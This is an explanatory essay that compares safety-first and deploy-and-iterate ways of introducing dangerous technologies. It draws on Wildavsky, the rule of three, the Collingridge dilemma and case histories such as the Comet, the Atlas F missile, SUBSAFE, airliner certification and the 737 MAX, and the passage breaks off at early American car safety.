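# Safety-first and deploy-and-iterate approaches to introducing powerful technologies

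## Two ways to introduce a dangerous technology

Safety-first and deploy-and-iterate are two approaches to bringing a powerful and possibly dangerous technology into general use. Safety-first means requiring evidence that the technology is acceptably safe before its general release. Deploy-and-iterate means releasing it before anyone fully knows its risks and correcting it from experience in use. Most countries take the safety-first approach to new medicines, while American carmakers have mostly sold cars first and corrected them later. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence face the same choice. OpenAI releases successive models and learns from each, a policy it calls iterative deployment.

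The two approaches are ends of a range, and American regulators have worked at many points along it. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States handled five technological risks, puts early pesticides near the deploy-and-iterate end. Farmers began using inorganic sprays in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling orchardists to wait until the blossom was over before spraying, and they quickly did so. The consequences of a bad reactor design were plainly unacceptable, so nuclear regulators assumed from the start that errors would happen. They demanded wide safety margins, backup systems and, in the early years, a containment building able to withstand the worst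 accident they thought credible.

Staged release falls between these two approaches. It widens access in steps, with a chance to stop or reverse at each one. Recombinant DNA research, which splices genetic material from one organism into another, is an example. In the mid-1970s some scientists feared that it would start new epidemics. The National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and allowed the rest only under varying degrees of containment. As researchers gained experience without any known harm, the agency permitted more experiments under lighter containment, and eventually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules.

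Under the safety-first approach, makers run trials, in which a limited number of people or machines use the product under observation, and an authority then grants a certificate or licence. In the strict version, called pre-market approval, nobody may sell the product until a public authority has judged the evidence about it. The maker may also have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The deploy-and-iterate approach works after sale, through incident reports, post-market surveillance (the systematic collection of such reports), recalls, and liability (the maker's duty to pay the people its product injures). Self-certification falls between the two approaches, since the maker declares its own product compliant and the authority checks afterwards.

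The choice of tools depends on who bears the burden of proof. At one extreme, as Morone and Woodhouse describe it, a new activity is presumed dangerous until its proponents show otherwise, and even a faint suspicion is enough to refuse it. At the other, it is presumed safe until the government produces compelling evidence of danger.

### Trial and error, and trial without error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic defence of deploy-and-iterate in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He had sketched it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written within days of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He thought critics of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with a rule that allowed no trials without a guarantee against error. He argued that this rule would prevent people from doing anything new and would have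 ruled out the steam engine.

Wildavsky's argument starts from the limits of foresight. The harms that might occur are endless compared with those that do, so proving a technology harmless means ruling out one hypothetical after another, at enormous expense. Meanwhile, the knowledge that would make the technology safer comes mostly from its failures. First models are rarely reliable, and fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors go uncorrected. He also argued that safety and harm come from the same acts and objects, which he called the axiom of connectedness. Blocking a new machine because of its dangers therefore also blocks any protection it would have brought and leaves the old hazards in place. The standard that follows, as quoted in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review essay on Wildavsky and others, is "net benefit" rather than "no harm".

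Wildavsky named the two strategies anticipation and resilience. *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of the book, defines anticipation as central control that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared. He usually preferred resilience because it requires less prediction. But a society needs spare wealth, knowledge and organisation to recover, and spending heavily on hypothetical dangers uses these up.

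Wildavsky thought anticipation was sometimes right, depending on what people knew or how large the harm could be. On Short's reading, he would anticipate only where people can predict the change well and also know what to do about it. Otherwise, he leaned towards resilience. He also agreed in the book that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had imagined a situation in which the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, and wrote that people would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

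These concessions are a clear guide to handling a hazard that is enormous and well understood, but much less so when the hazard is poorly understood, because prediction is weak and recovery may be impossible. In 1979, Wildavsky suggested guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and otherwise relying on variety, so that a nation with several sources of energy could survive the failure of one. This is sensible for energy supply, but variety helps only if a failure in one part doesn't spread to the others.

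Morone and Woodhouse identify four features that make trial and error a poor method for some hazards. The trial may cover a very large area, even the whole globe, so that one error reaches everyone. The damage may be irreversible, as when a contaminated aquifer takes centuries to recover. Feedback may come late, as it did with the insecticide DDT, where persuasive evidence of harm took some twenty-five years to accumulate. There may also be too many possible sources of harm to monitor; more than sixty thousand chemicals were in commercial use in the United States when they wrote. Yet they found that Wildavsky's method had worked better for pesticides than they had expected, although long delays slowed the learning. They advised putting protections against the worst outcomes in place first, and then learning by trial and error with those protections in place.

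Short also objected that Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms but said little about who gets which. A society that is safer on average is unlikely to comfort people who suffer from someone else's error. Short also doubted that experience deserves so much of the credit. Many hazards were discovered through scientific study and public health monitoring, some of which might never have existed without governments more active than Wildavsky wanted. This matters for deploy-and-iterate generally, because people can learn from a released product only if someone collects the reports. It also separates two sources of knowledge that economic models of release treat as learning by doing, through wider use, and learning by waiting, through research and time.

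### The precautionary principle

The opposing view is usually called the precautionary principle, though its wordings vary considerably in strength. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky, quotes and attacks the version San Francisco enacted in 2003. Under that version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to people or nature, "lack of full scientific certainty about cause and effect" is not a sufficient reason for the city to postpone preventive measures.

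This rule is narrower than trial without error. It applies only above a threshold, and it removes one excuse for delay, that the science is not yet settled. It does not require a ban or proof from the maker that no harm will occur. The DDT case suggests the reasoning behind it. If proof takes twenty-five years and the damage is permanent, waiting for proof means accepting the damage. Early action can also be limited. When scientists predicted in the 1970s that fluorocarbons would thin the ozone layer, the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used them, based on theory alone, but left refrigerants on sale because they seemed more essential.

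Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that the principle assumes a regulation will do more for health than the alternative, which its users ought to prove. They argue that every regulation also harms health in some way, and that the principle lets officials ignore that harm. This goes too far as a reading of the San Francisco text, which bars officials from postponing a measure because of uncertainty alone but still lets them reject one because it would do more harm than good.

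The objection is much stronger against the Delaney Clause, an American food law that prohibited any carcinogenic additive, regardless of its potency, quantity, or benefits. Morone and Woodhouse reported that regulators had rarely applied it. Laboratories had become so good at detecting traces that they could find questionable chemicals in almost every food.

### False approval and false rejection

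The two sides disagree largely about which mistake to fear. A false approval releases something that does more harm than good, while a false rejection withholds or delays something that does more good than harm. (Statisticians call these Type 1 and Type 2 errors, but which is which depends on whether the starting hypothesis is "safe" or "dangerous", so the plain names are clearer.) With the same evidence, a stricter standard for release produces fewer false approvals but more false rejections, and only better evidence reduces both.

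The victims of a false approval can usually be identified. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency approved a pesticide, leptophos, for use on lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence suggesting that it caused nervous disorders. Workers at the factory in Bayport, Texas, that made it then developed severe nervous disorders, which could be blamed on the agency's decision. Newspapers and broadcasters reported the cases, and the agency quickly withdrew its approval.

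The victims of a false rejection can't be identified. Suppose a new device would prevent 500 deaths a year and a regulator takes two years longer than necessary to clear it. A thousand people die who could have been saved, but their death certificates give the ordinary cause, and their relatives can't know that the device would have saved them. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason magazine's review of Wildavsky's book, says of such lives that "we can never know how or whose." Similarly, if the experiments prohibited by the recombinant DNA rules were as harmless as later experience suggested, the rules delayed whatever those experiments would have found, and nobody can identify who lost by the delay.

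The law adds to the imbalance because people injured by a product can sue its maker, while people who never got the product cannot. According to Short, Wildavsky complained that American courts had moved so far towards liability without fault that firms were keeping new products off the market to avoid lawsuits. Short replied that liability had also failed to deter companies from causing injuries that stay hidden for years. Both complaints can be true, since each concerns victims who are hard to identify.

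None of this determines how many false rejections a regulator should accept to prevent one false approval. Giving the invisible victims equal weight favours faster release when the worst possible error is modest, but may favour slower release when it is catastrophic.

### What a clean record proves

Better evidence would help everyone, but there is a limit to how much of it testing can provide, and the limit takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose a product causes a certain harm with probability r each time someone uses it. The chance of getting through one trial without the harm is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n independent trials without it is (1 − r)^n. Now suppose n trials have produced no harm at all. The largest value of r still reasonably compatible with that result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the one that would give a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

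(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, solves this by taking natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × log(1 − r) = log(0.05), or about −3. When r is small, log(1 − r) is very nearly −r. So nr ≈ 3, and

r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons tempted to read too much into a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations of one kind without a disaster can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is below about 3/300, or 1 percent. The exact solution of the equation is 0.99 percent, so the approximation is close. If other surgeons perform the operation on 100,000 people, the clean record is still compatible with up to about 1,000 disasters.

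Ruling out a rarer harm takes a proportionately larger study. Showing that a risk is below one in 100,000 requires 300,000 trials without a failure. If the true risk were one in 100,000, a study of 3,000 people would find no harm about 97 percent of the time, and release to ten million people would then harm about a hundred of them. *A Look at the Rule of Three* specifies that the bound also assumes independent trials, and a thousand runs of the same program on the same input are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

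Safety-first regulators therefore cannot become certain about rare harms through any amount of testing they are likely to require. The same arithmetic applies to evidence from release. If a technology has been used for a limited period without a disaster, that record only puts an upper limit on the disaster's probability, and even a low limit may be too high if the disaster would be irreversible. Release does provide a very large sample, which is valuable for learning about harms that are rare, individually bearable and quick to appear.

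A safety case does more than a test report because it can use evidence other than counts of trials. It starts from a claim, for instance that a leak of cooling water in a particular reactor will not expose the neighbouring town to radiation. It then divides the claim into parts, such as that the emergency cooling will start and that, if it fails, the building will hold the pressure. Each part is supported by calculations, design margins and experiments on components, so engineers don't have to melt down a reactor 300,000 times. Morone and Woodhouse point out that even a few deliberate meltdowns would probably settle little, since a meltdown can take many courses and each test would follow only one. Engineers ran smaller tests instead, such as one in Idaho in 1985 in which they drained the coolant from a small reactor to study what escaped.

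The weakness of a safety case is that it can omit a hazard nobody thought of. Adding protections does not necessarily solve this problem. Wildavsky and Nichols warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that a plant's safety systems may interfere with one another, so a safety case that examines each system separately can miss a danger created by the precautions themselves.

### The Collingridge dilemma

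If tests before release cannot find every danger but use eventually reveals them, the natural response is to release the technology, watch it and correct it. The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why correction may then come too late. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) quotes his statement of the problem. Early on, when society can still control a technology, too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow."

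The second half of the dilemma holds because people build their lives and businesses around a technology once they have it. Firms invest in it, workers train for it, and everyone who profits from it has a reason to resist restrictions. Even a simple technical fix may then be politically impossible. The dilemma therefore counts against both approaches in their pure forms, because a safety-first regulator has to decide with too little knowledge, while a deploy-and-iterate regulator may learn what is wrong only after losing the power to change it.

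Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that remain easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, including keeping alternatives available, making performance less sensitive to error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Staged release follows the same logic, since developers try to learn about a technology while few users depend on it. However, it can't reveal harms that appear only at large scale, such as the damage aerosol sprays did to the ozone layer.

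Since 1980, technologies have proved easier to control than the dilemma in its starkest form would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well. Some technologies were new but did harm by familiar means, such as known pollutants, so regulators could understand the risk without fully understanding the invention. The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation were harder to calculate, but they were concentrated in systems run by competent organisations, where engineers could build in several layers of protection. Risks that arise in scientific research, before anyone deploys a product, have also proved comparatively manageable. Even these successes depended on some luck, because regulators often caught up only after the harmful activity had spread, which is good enough only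 if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. The article's harder cases include risks that work by newly identified mechanisms, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

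## Aircraft and missiles: from fly-fix-fly to certification

Early aviation engineers learned much of what they knew about safety from crashes. They flew a design until it failed, worked out why, corrected it and flew it again, a practice they came to call fly-fix-fly. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2003) describes how investigators reconstructed the causes of an accident, manufacturers and operators acted to prevent another with the same causes, and their corrections eventually entered standards, codes of practice and regulations.

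The method works well where new designs resemble old ones, because a lesson from one aircraft then applies to the next. Airliners mostly fit this description, since their makers are slow to adopt untried technology. When they introduced computerised flight controls and screen-based cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft rose, according to Leveson, and pilots began to make different kinds of mistakes. Another drawback of the method is that people usually correct a new cause of accidents only after it has caused at least one.

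Engineers also tried to prevent accidents rather than relying on fly-fix-fly alone. Leveson argues in *Safety-III* that prevention has always been the main emphasis of safety work in nearly every industry. But engineers can only test for dangers they understand, as the makers of the first jet airliner discovered.

### The Comet

The British company de Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946, and it entered passenger service on 2 May 1952. To be economical at jet speeds, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time. Passengers could not survive long in air that thin, so the cabin pressure had to be about 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, a difference some 50 percent greater than usual. Every flight therefore stretched the cabin's aluminium skin and then let it relax. Metal that easily bears a load once may crack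 after bearing it thousands of times, which engineers call fatigue.

De Havilland knew it was going beyond earlier experience and tested more than the rules required. The public inquiry's report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), says that British rules called for a test at one and a third times the working pressure. The company tested two large sections of cabin at double the working pressure. De Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which examined new airliners for the British government, both believed that a cabin able to survive this would not fail from fatigue in service. Engineers began to doubt this in mid-1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers. The following summer de Havilland applied the working pressure to the front test section about 16,000 more times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The company expected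 a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, so it considered the cabin safe by a wide margin.

By then one Comet had broken up in a storm near Calcutta, on 2 May 1953, killing 43 people. An Indian inquiry blamed the gusts or the pilot's handling of them. On 10 January 1954 a second Comet broke up in good weather near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. Its operator, the British Overseas Airways Corporation, suspended Comet services, and a committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Board reviewed every cause its members could think of. They thought fire was the most likely. They considered fatigue mainly in the wings, because the 1953 test seemed to have ruled it out in the cabin. Engineers modified the fleet against each suspected cause, and the Board's chairman told the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed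 on 23 March, although nobody knew why the aircraft had crashed. Sixteen days later another Comet fell into the sea near Naples, killing 21, and the minister withdrew the type's certificate.

The government now turned to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a state laboratory whose engineers knew little about how de Havilland had designed the cabin. They lowered a Comet's fuselage into a tank, filled both with water, and pumped extra water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. They used water because a failure under air pressure would have had the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. This aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, its skin split at the corner of a window. Gauges at other window corners then indicated a stress of more than 40,000 pounds per square inch, about two-thirds of what the metal could bear.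 De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that figure was an average over two or three inches of skin and was therefore lower than the peak at the edge.

Meanwhile the Royal Navy recovered about 70 percent of the Elba aircraft from the sea bed. A piece of the cabin roof showed signs of fatigue beside a window, and the inquiry concluded that fatigue had burst the cabin. The Naples wreck lay too deep to recover, and the minister told the House of Commons that the same cause was possible there but unproven (Hansard, 1955).

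De Havilland's fatigue test overestimated the cabin's life at least fivefold, largely because the company had already tested the same fuselage at double the ordinary pressure. The earlier test had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was greatest, and this reduced the stress there when the company later applied ordinary pressure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* treats that reuse as the significant mistake. No Comet in service had been toughened in this way. The Elba aircraft failed after 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft after 900. Even a fair test of one cabin would have left doubt about the others, because structures built to the same drawings can differ ninefold in the number of loadings they survive.

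Hundreds of safe flights in service by newer Comets were also weak evidence that older ones were safe. The rule of three assumes that every trial carries the same risk, but fatigue in the cabin makes each flight a little more dangerous than the last.

The inquiry did not blame de Havilland, which had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice. From 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been strength-tested. Wanhill, Molent and Barter credit the accidents with making the industry generally aware that airframes have a limited life, and with showing the importance of fail-safe design, in which other parts carry the load if one cracks. Boeing designed its 707 on that principle, whereas de Havilland had designed the Comet to last for a set number of flights. Regulators later combined the two ideas in "damage tolerance" standards, under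 which an aircraft must stay safe with specified damage until the next inspection can find it.

The Comet took four years to return to airline service, which gave rival manufacturers an opportunity. The whole industry learned something important from fly-fix-fly, but 21 people died because flights resumed before anyone had identified the fault.

### Missiles and system safety

The US Air Force had long tolerated accidents on a scale that no airline could. Between 1952 and 1966 it lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 people, and most investigations blamed the pilots. Investigators could not blame pilots when the Air Force's first intercontinental missiles began blowing up in the same period.

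These early projects made every designer and manager responsible for safety but put nobody in charge of the safety of the whole missile. Many dangers arose where one person's part met another's. Leveson's main example is the Atlas F, which stood in an underground silo and rose on a lift for launch. Four of the 71 missiles exploded in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The designers of one silo had chosen the lift's counterweights to raise a fuelled missile, without considering that a crew might have to lower one after an exercise. The first time a crew tried to lower one, the lift held until the last five feet, then dropped the missile, and the explosion widened the silo from 40 feet to about 100. At another silo, the oxygen level indicated an imminent disaster, but the people in charge continued a test against the safety engineer's advice, and the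 resulting fire destroyed the missile.

Investigators found so many other faults that fixing them would have cost more than the Atlas F was worth to the Air Force, which retired the missile and brought forward its successor, Minuteman.

Fly-fix-fly worked badly for missiles, for reasons that mostly did not apply to airliners. The designs were new, so past accidents did little to help predict the next one. The Air Force could run only a limited number of tests, and each failure could destroy an expensive weapon and its silo. When missiles carried nuclear warheads, even a first accident was unacceptable.

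The replacement, called system safety, tries to find hazards while the design is still easy to change. Leveson reports that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions affecting safety in the earliest stages of a project. They first list the conditions that could lead to a loss, then change the design to remove or control them. One technique, the fault tree, starts with an unwanted event, such as an accidental launch, and works backwards through the combinations of faults and mistakes that could produce it. Engineers also look for accidents that could happen even when every component does what its designer intended. In the Atlas silo, the designers had left lowering a fuelled missile out of the requirements, so better counterweights of the same kind would not have saved it.

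The Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962 and made Minuteman the first weapon with a formal system safety programme. In 1966 the Department of Defense required such programmes on all its development contracts, and in 1969 it issued a common standard. NASA adopted similar methods after a 1967 fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts.

These histories explain why engineers changed methods, but they are weaker evidence of how much the change improved safety. Minuteman had a safety programme, but it also burned solid fuel, which by itself removed one of the worst dangers of the liquid-fuelled Atlas. Stronger evidence comes from the Titan rocket, on which managers had cut back safety work by 1999. That year, analysts assessing launch risks considered only problems that had occurred on earlier flights. They rated an error in the software's constants as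 a low risk because none had caused trouble before. Such an error then sent a military satellite into a useless orbit, at a cost of about $1.2 billion for the satellite and its launcher.

### SUBSAFE

The record of SUBSAFE, the American navy's submarine safety programme, is easier to count. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) lists 15 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. NAVSEA, the navy's engineering command, counts 16 in *USS Thresher* (2023). The last of them, the nuclear-powered *Thresher*, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard.

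A court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had failed and flooded the *Thresher*'s engine room. The seawater shut down the reactor, and ice in the air system then stopped the crew from blowing water out of the ballast tanks to surface. The submarine had about 3,000 such joints. At its last overhaul, inspectors had checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14 percent substandard. The Navy let the submarine sail even though, at that rate, more than 400 of its joints may have been faulty.

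SUBSAFE began less than two months after the loss. It focuses on keeping water out of the hull and getting the submarine back to the surface if water enters. Each certified part needs a record of a measurement, observation or test that somebody else can verify, and a calculated probability of failure does not count. The programme also separates responsibility for cost and schedule from authority over safety. The manager responsible for cost and schedule may choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a third group checks that both have followed the rules. These duties continue through maintenance and operation for the life of the submarine.

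By 2023, 60 years after the *Thresher* sank, the Navy had not lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification. The only submarine it lost in that time, the *Scorpion* in 1968, was not certified. The Navy had postponed its SUBSAFE inspections and several safety changes to shorten an overhaul.

This comparison is less reliable than a controlled experiment because losses had already become less frequent before SUBSAFE. Only two of the 15 on Leveson's list occurred after 1949. Even at that lower rate of one every seven years, the Navy would have lost eight or nine more submarines by 2023 if the size and use of its fleet had stayed the same. The loss of the *Scorpion* is weaker evidence for the programme than it seems, because Leveson thinks one of its own torpedoes probably exploded, and SUBSAFE does not cover weapons safety. NAVSEA regards the cause as unknown. The loss of the *Thresher* supports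 the programme more directly. A U.S. Naval Institute article, which draws on inquiry records that the Navy began releasing in 2020, concludes that SUBSAFE could have prevented it.

### How an airliner gets its certificate

Civil aviation combined both approaches. The industry continued to learn from accidents, but manufacturers also needed a regulator's approval before an aircraft could carry passengers. A regulator's approval of a design is called a type certificate, and the American and European procedures for getting one are broadly similar.

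The maker first agrees with the authority on which rules apply to the aircraft. For a new version of an existing model, many unchanged parts can keep their older approval. Engineers then go through each function of the aircraft, such as steering or braking, and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked at the wrong time. They assign each failure to a hazard class based on its effect, and the class determines how rare the failure must be.

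| Hazard class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possible injuries | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

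The rules also forbid any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is. The maker must then support its claims with calculations, laboratory tests and test flights. If the evidence satisfies the authority, the authority issues the type certificate. It also approves the factory and each finished aircraft separately. Fixing continues after release, because the authority can issue airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to inspect, repair or change the aircraft.

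Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from the accident record. Airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such system-caused accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Dividing the limit equally among them allows each failure to occur at most once in a billion hours.

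Nobody can confirm this figure by flying. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Makers instead measure the failure rates of parts and combine them. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. A maker can demonstrate a rate like that with 300,000 hours of testing. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion. This calculation doesn't hold if one event can disable both systems, such as a burst engine that cuts both sets of pipes, so engineers spend much of their effort keeping the systems apart.

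Software is harder to certify, because it does not wear out and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that if separate teams wrote different programs for the same task, proving that their errors were independent would take as much testing as proving the reliability of one program directly. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a similar limit. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for some number of hours without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for as long again without failing.

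Regulators therefore judge flight software mainly by how its developers wrote and checked it, and they set the strictest requirements where a failure would be catastrophic. This approach catches many differences between the specification and what the program does, but it gives much less protection when the specification itself is dangerous.

### Seventy years of fixes

The combination has worked well. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated the chance that a passenger who boards a scheduled flight anywhere in the world will die in an accident or attack. It was about one in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977, one in 2.7 million in 1998 to 2007, and one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, roughly halving every decade. In the safest groups of countries it was about one in 80 million. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted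 seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. A single crash can still account for much of a year's deaths. In June 2025 an Air India flight crashed in Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board.

No one can say exactly how much each practice contributed to this improvement, since engines, radar and pilot training also improved. But it would have been hard to achieve without investigators who could find the causes of accidents and tell everyone about them. The Comet investigation shows why their independence matters. The first committee, which included the airline, the maker and the certifying body, accepted the maker's fatigue test, but the outside laboratory decided to repeat it on a whole aircraft. In 1975 Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the department that includes the FAA, partly so that the board could criticise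 the regulator freely. International rules also make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and leave blame to other proceedings.

Confidential reporting lets the industry learn from errors that have not yet killed anyone. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The FAA then paid for a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could fine them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so these reports supply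 far more evidence than crashes do.

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, but the crew managed to land. The FAA let McDonnell Douglas arrange repairs voluntarily instead of ordering them. Two years later the door of another DC-10 blew off near Paris and 346 people died. The FAA's head explained why he still considered the door safe by saying, "Of course it is safe, we certified it," according to an account of an interview quoted in Leveson's 2003 paper.

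### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crashes less than five months apart also killed 346 people. Certification should have prevented the first crash and, when it didn't, learning from that crash should have prevented the second.

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 as a new version of an airliner the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail, without any command from the pilots. Two sensors measured the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

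The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees whom it authorised to act on its behalf. There is a reasonable case for this, because a maker knows its design better than any regulator can. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's Comet inquiry had considered whether the Board's inspectors should replace the manufacturers' own, and advised against it on the grounds that the producer had to be responsible for quality. But that arrangement mostly concerned whether workers had built parts correctly. With MCAS, the critical judgement was how bad a malfunction would be, and judging it severe would have cost Boeing money and caused delays.

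Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Had Boeing classed it as "catastrophic", the rule against single faults would have barred the company from relying on one sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the House Transportation Committee (2020). Boeing later gave MCAS much greater power to move the tail. A panel of regulators from ten authorities reported in 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of the finished function as a whole. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

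The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading from one sensor had caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly. The software worked as its designers had specified, so checking the code against its specification could not have caught the danger.

The FAA and Boeing responded with fly-fix-fly. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to counter a runaway tail stabilizer, while Boeing began changing the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying even after its engineers estimated in December that, without a design correction, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. That estimate already assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly.

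The decision looks worse in hindsight than it did under the FAA's own estimate, which covered about 4,800 aircraft over several decades. The few hundred MAXs then in service would do about a thousandth of that flying in the next four months, so the implied chance of another crash in that time was roughly one in a hundred. The FAA could regard this as a tolerable risk while it waited for better software. But the estimate depended on an untested guess about how pilots would respond. Boeing had made the same kind of guess before certification, and the Lion Air crew's failure to recover was evidence against it.

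On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its pilots had switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, as the directive advised, but could not move it back by hand at the speed they were flying. China grounded the MAX the next day, and most other countries soon followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. Unlike the British authorities, who resumed Comet flights in 1954 without knowing what was wrong with the aircraft, the FAA knew the likely cause in 2018 and had a forecast of further crashes, but relied on a temporary remedy that it had not tested with ordinary crews.

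The grounding lasted 20 months. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once for each high-nose event, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also required new simulator training. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which strengthened the FAA's control over the company employees who certify aircraft on the agency's behalf and required makers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The act also required the FAA to re-examine its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. In 2024 the FAA updated its rules for assessing system failures and required aircraft makers to run formal safety management systems.

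These reforms did not fix Boeing's manufacturing problems. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA temporarily grounded similar aircraft and capped MAX production at 38 a month, a limit it raised to 42 in October 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision and found the FAA's oversight ineffective.

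The FAA nevertheless continued to delegate certification work to Boeing. It took back the final safety approval of each new MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue these approvals again, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. Boeing's wider authority to certify on the FAA's behalf, which the agency renewed in June 2025, runs until 2028.

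## Cars: sold first, corrected by standards and recalls

American carmakers have never needed anything like an aircraft's type certificate before selling a car, and until the late 1960s they faced almost no federal safety rules. States licensed drivers and required working lights and brakes, but few officials considered what a crash did to the people inside the car.

This approach worked by one measure, deaths per mile driven. The US rate fell from about 24 road deaths per 100 million miles in the early 1920s to about five in 1960, as roads, tyres, brakes and drivers improved. But Americans drove so much more that yearly deaths nearly tripled over the same period. The death rate also began to rise in the early 1960s, reaching 5.5 in 1966, when more than 50,000 people died.

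### The second collision

The usual remedy for road deaths was to improve the driver. Reformers had lost faith in this by 1966, according to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017), because police campaigns, driving lessons and advertising had not stopped the deaths. Reformers did not expect the market to help either. Ford had advertised a package of safety features in 1956, including optional seat belts, and the industry concluded from the results that safety did not sell.

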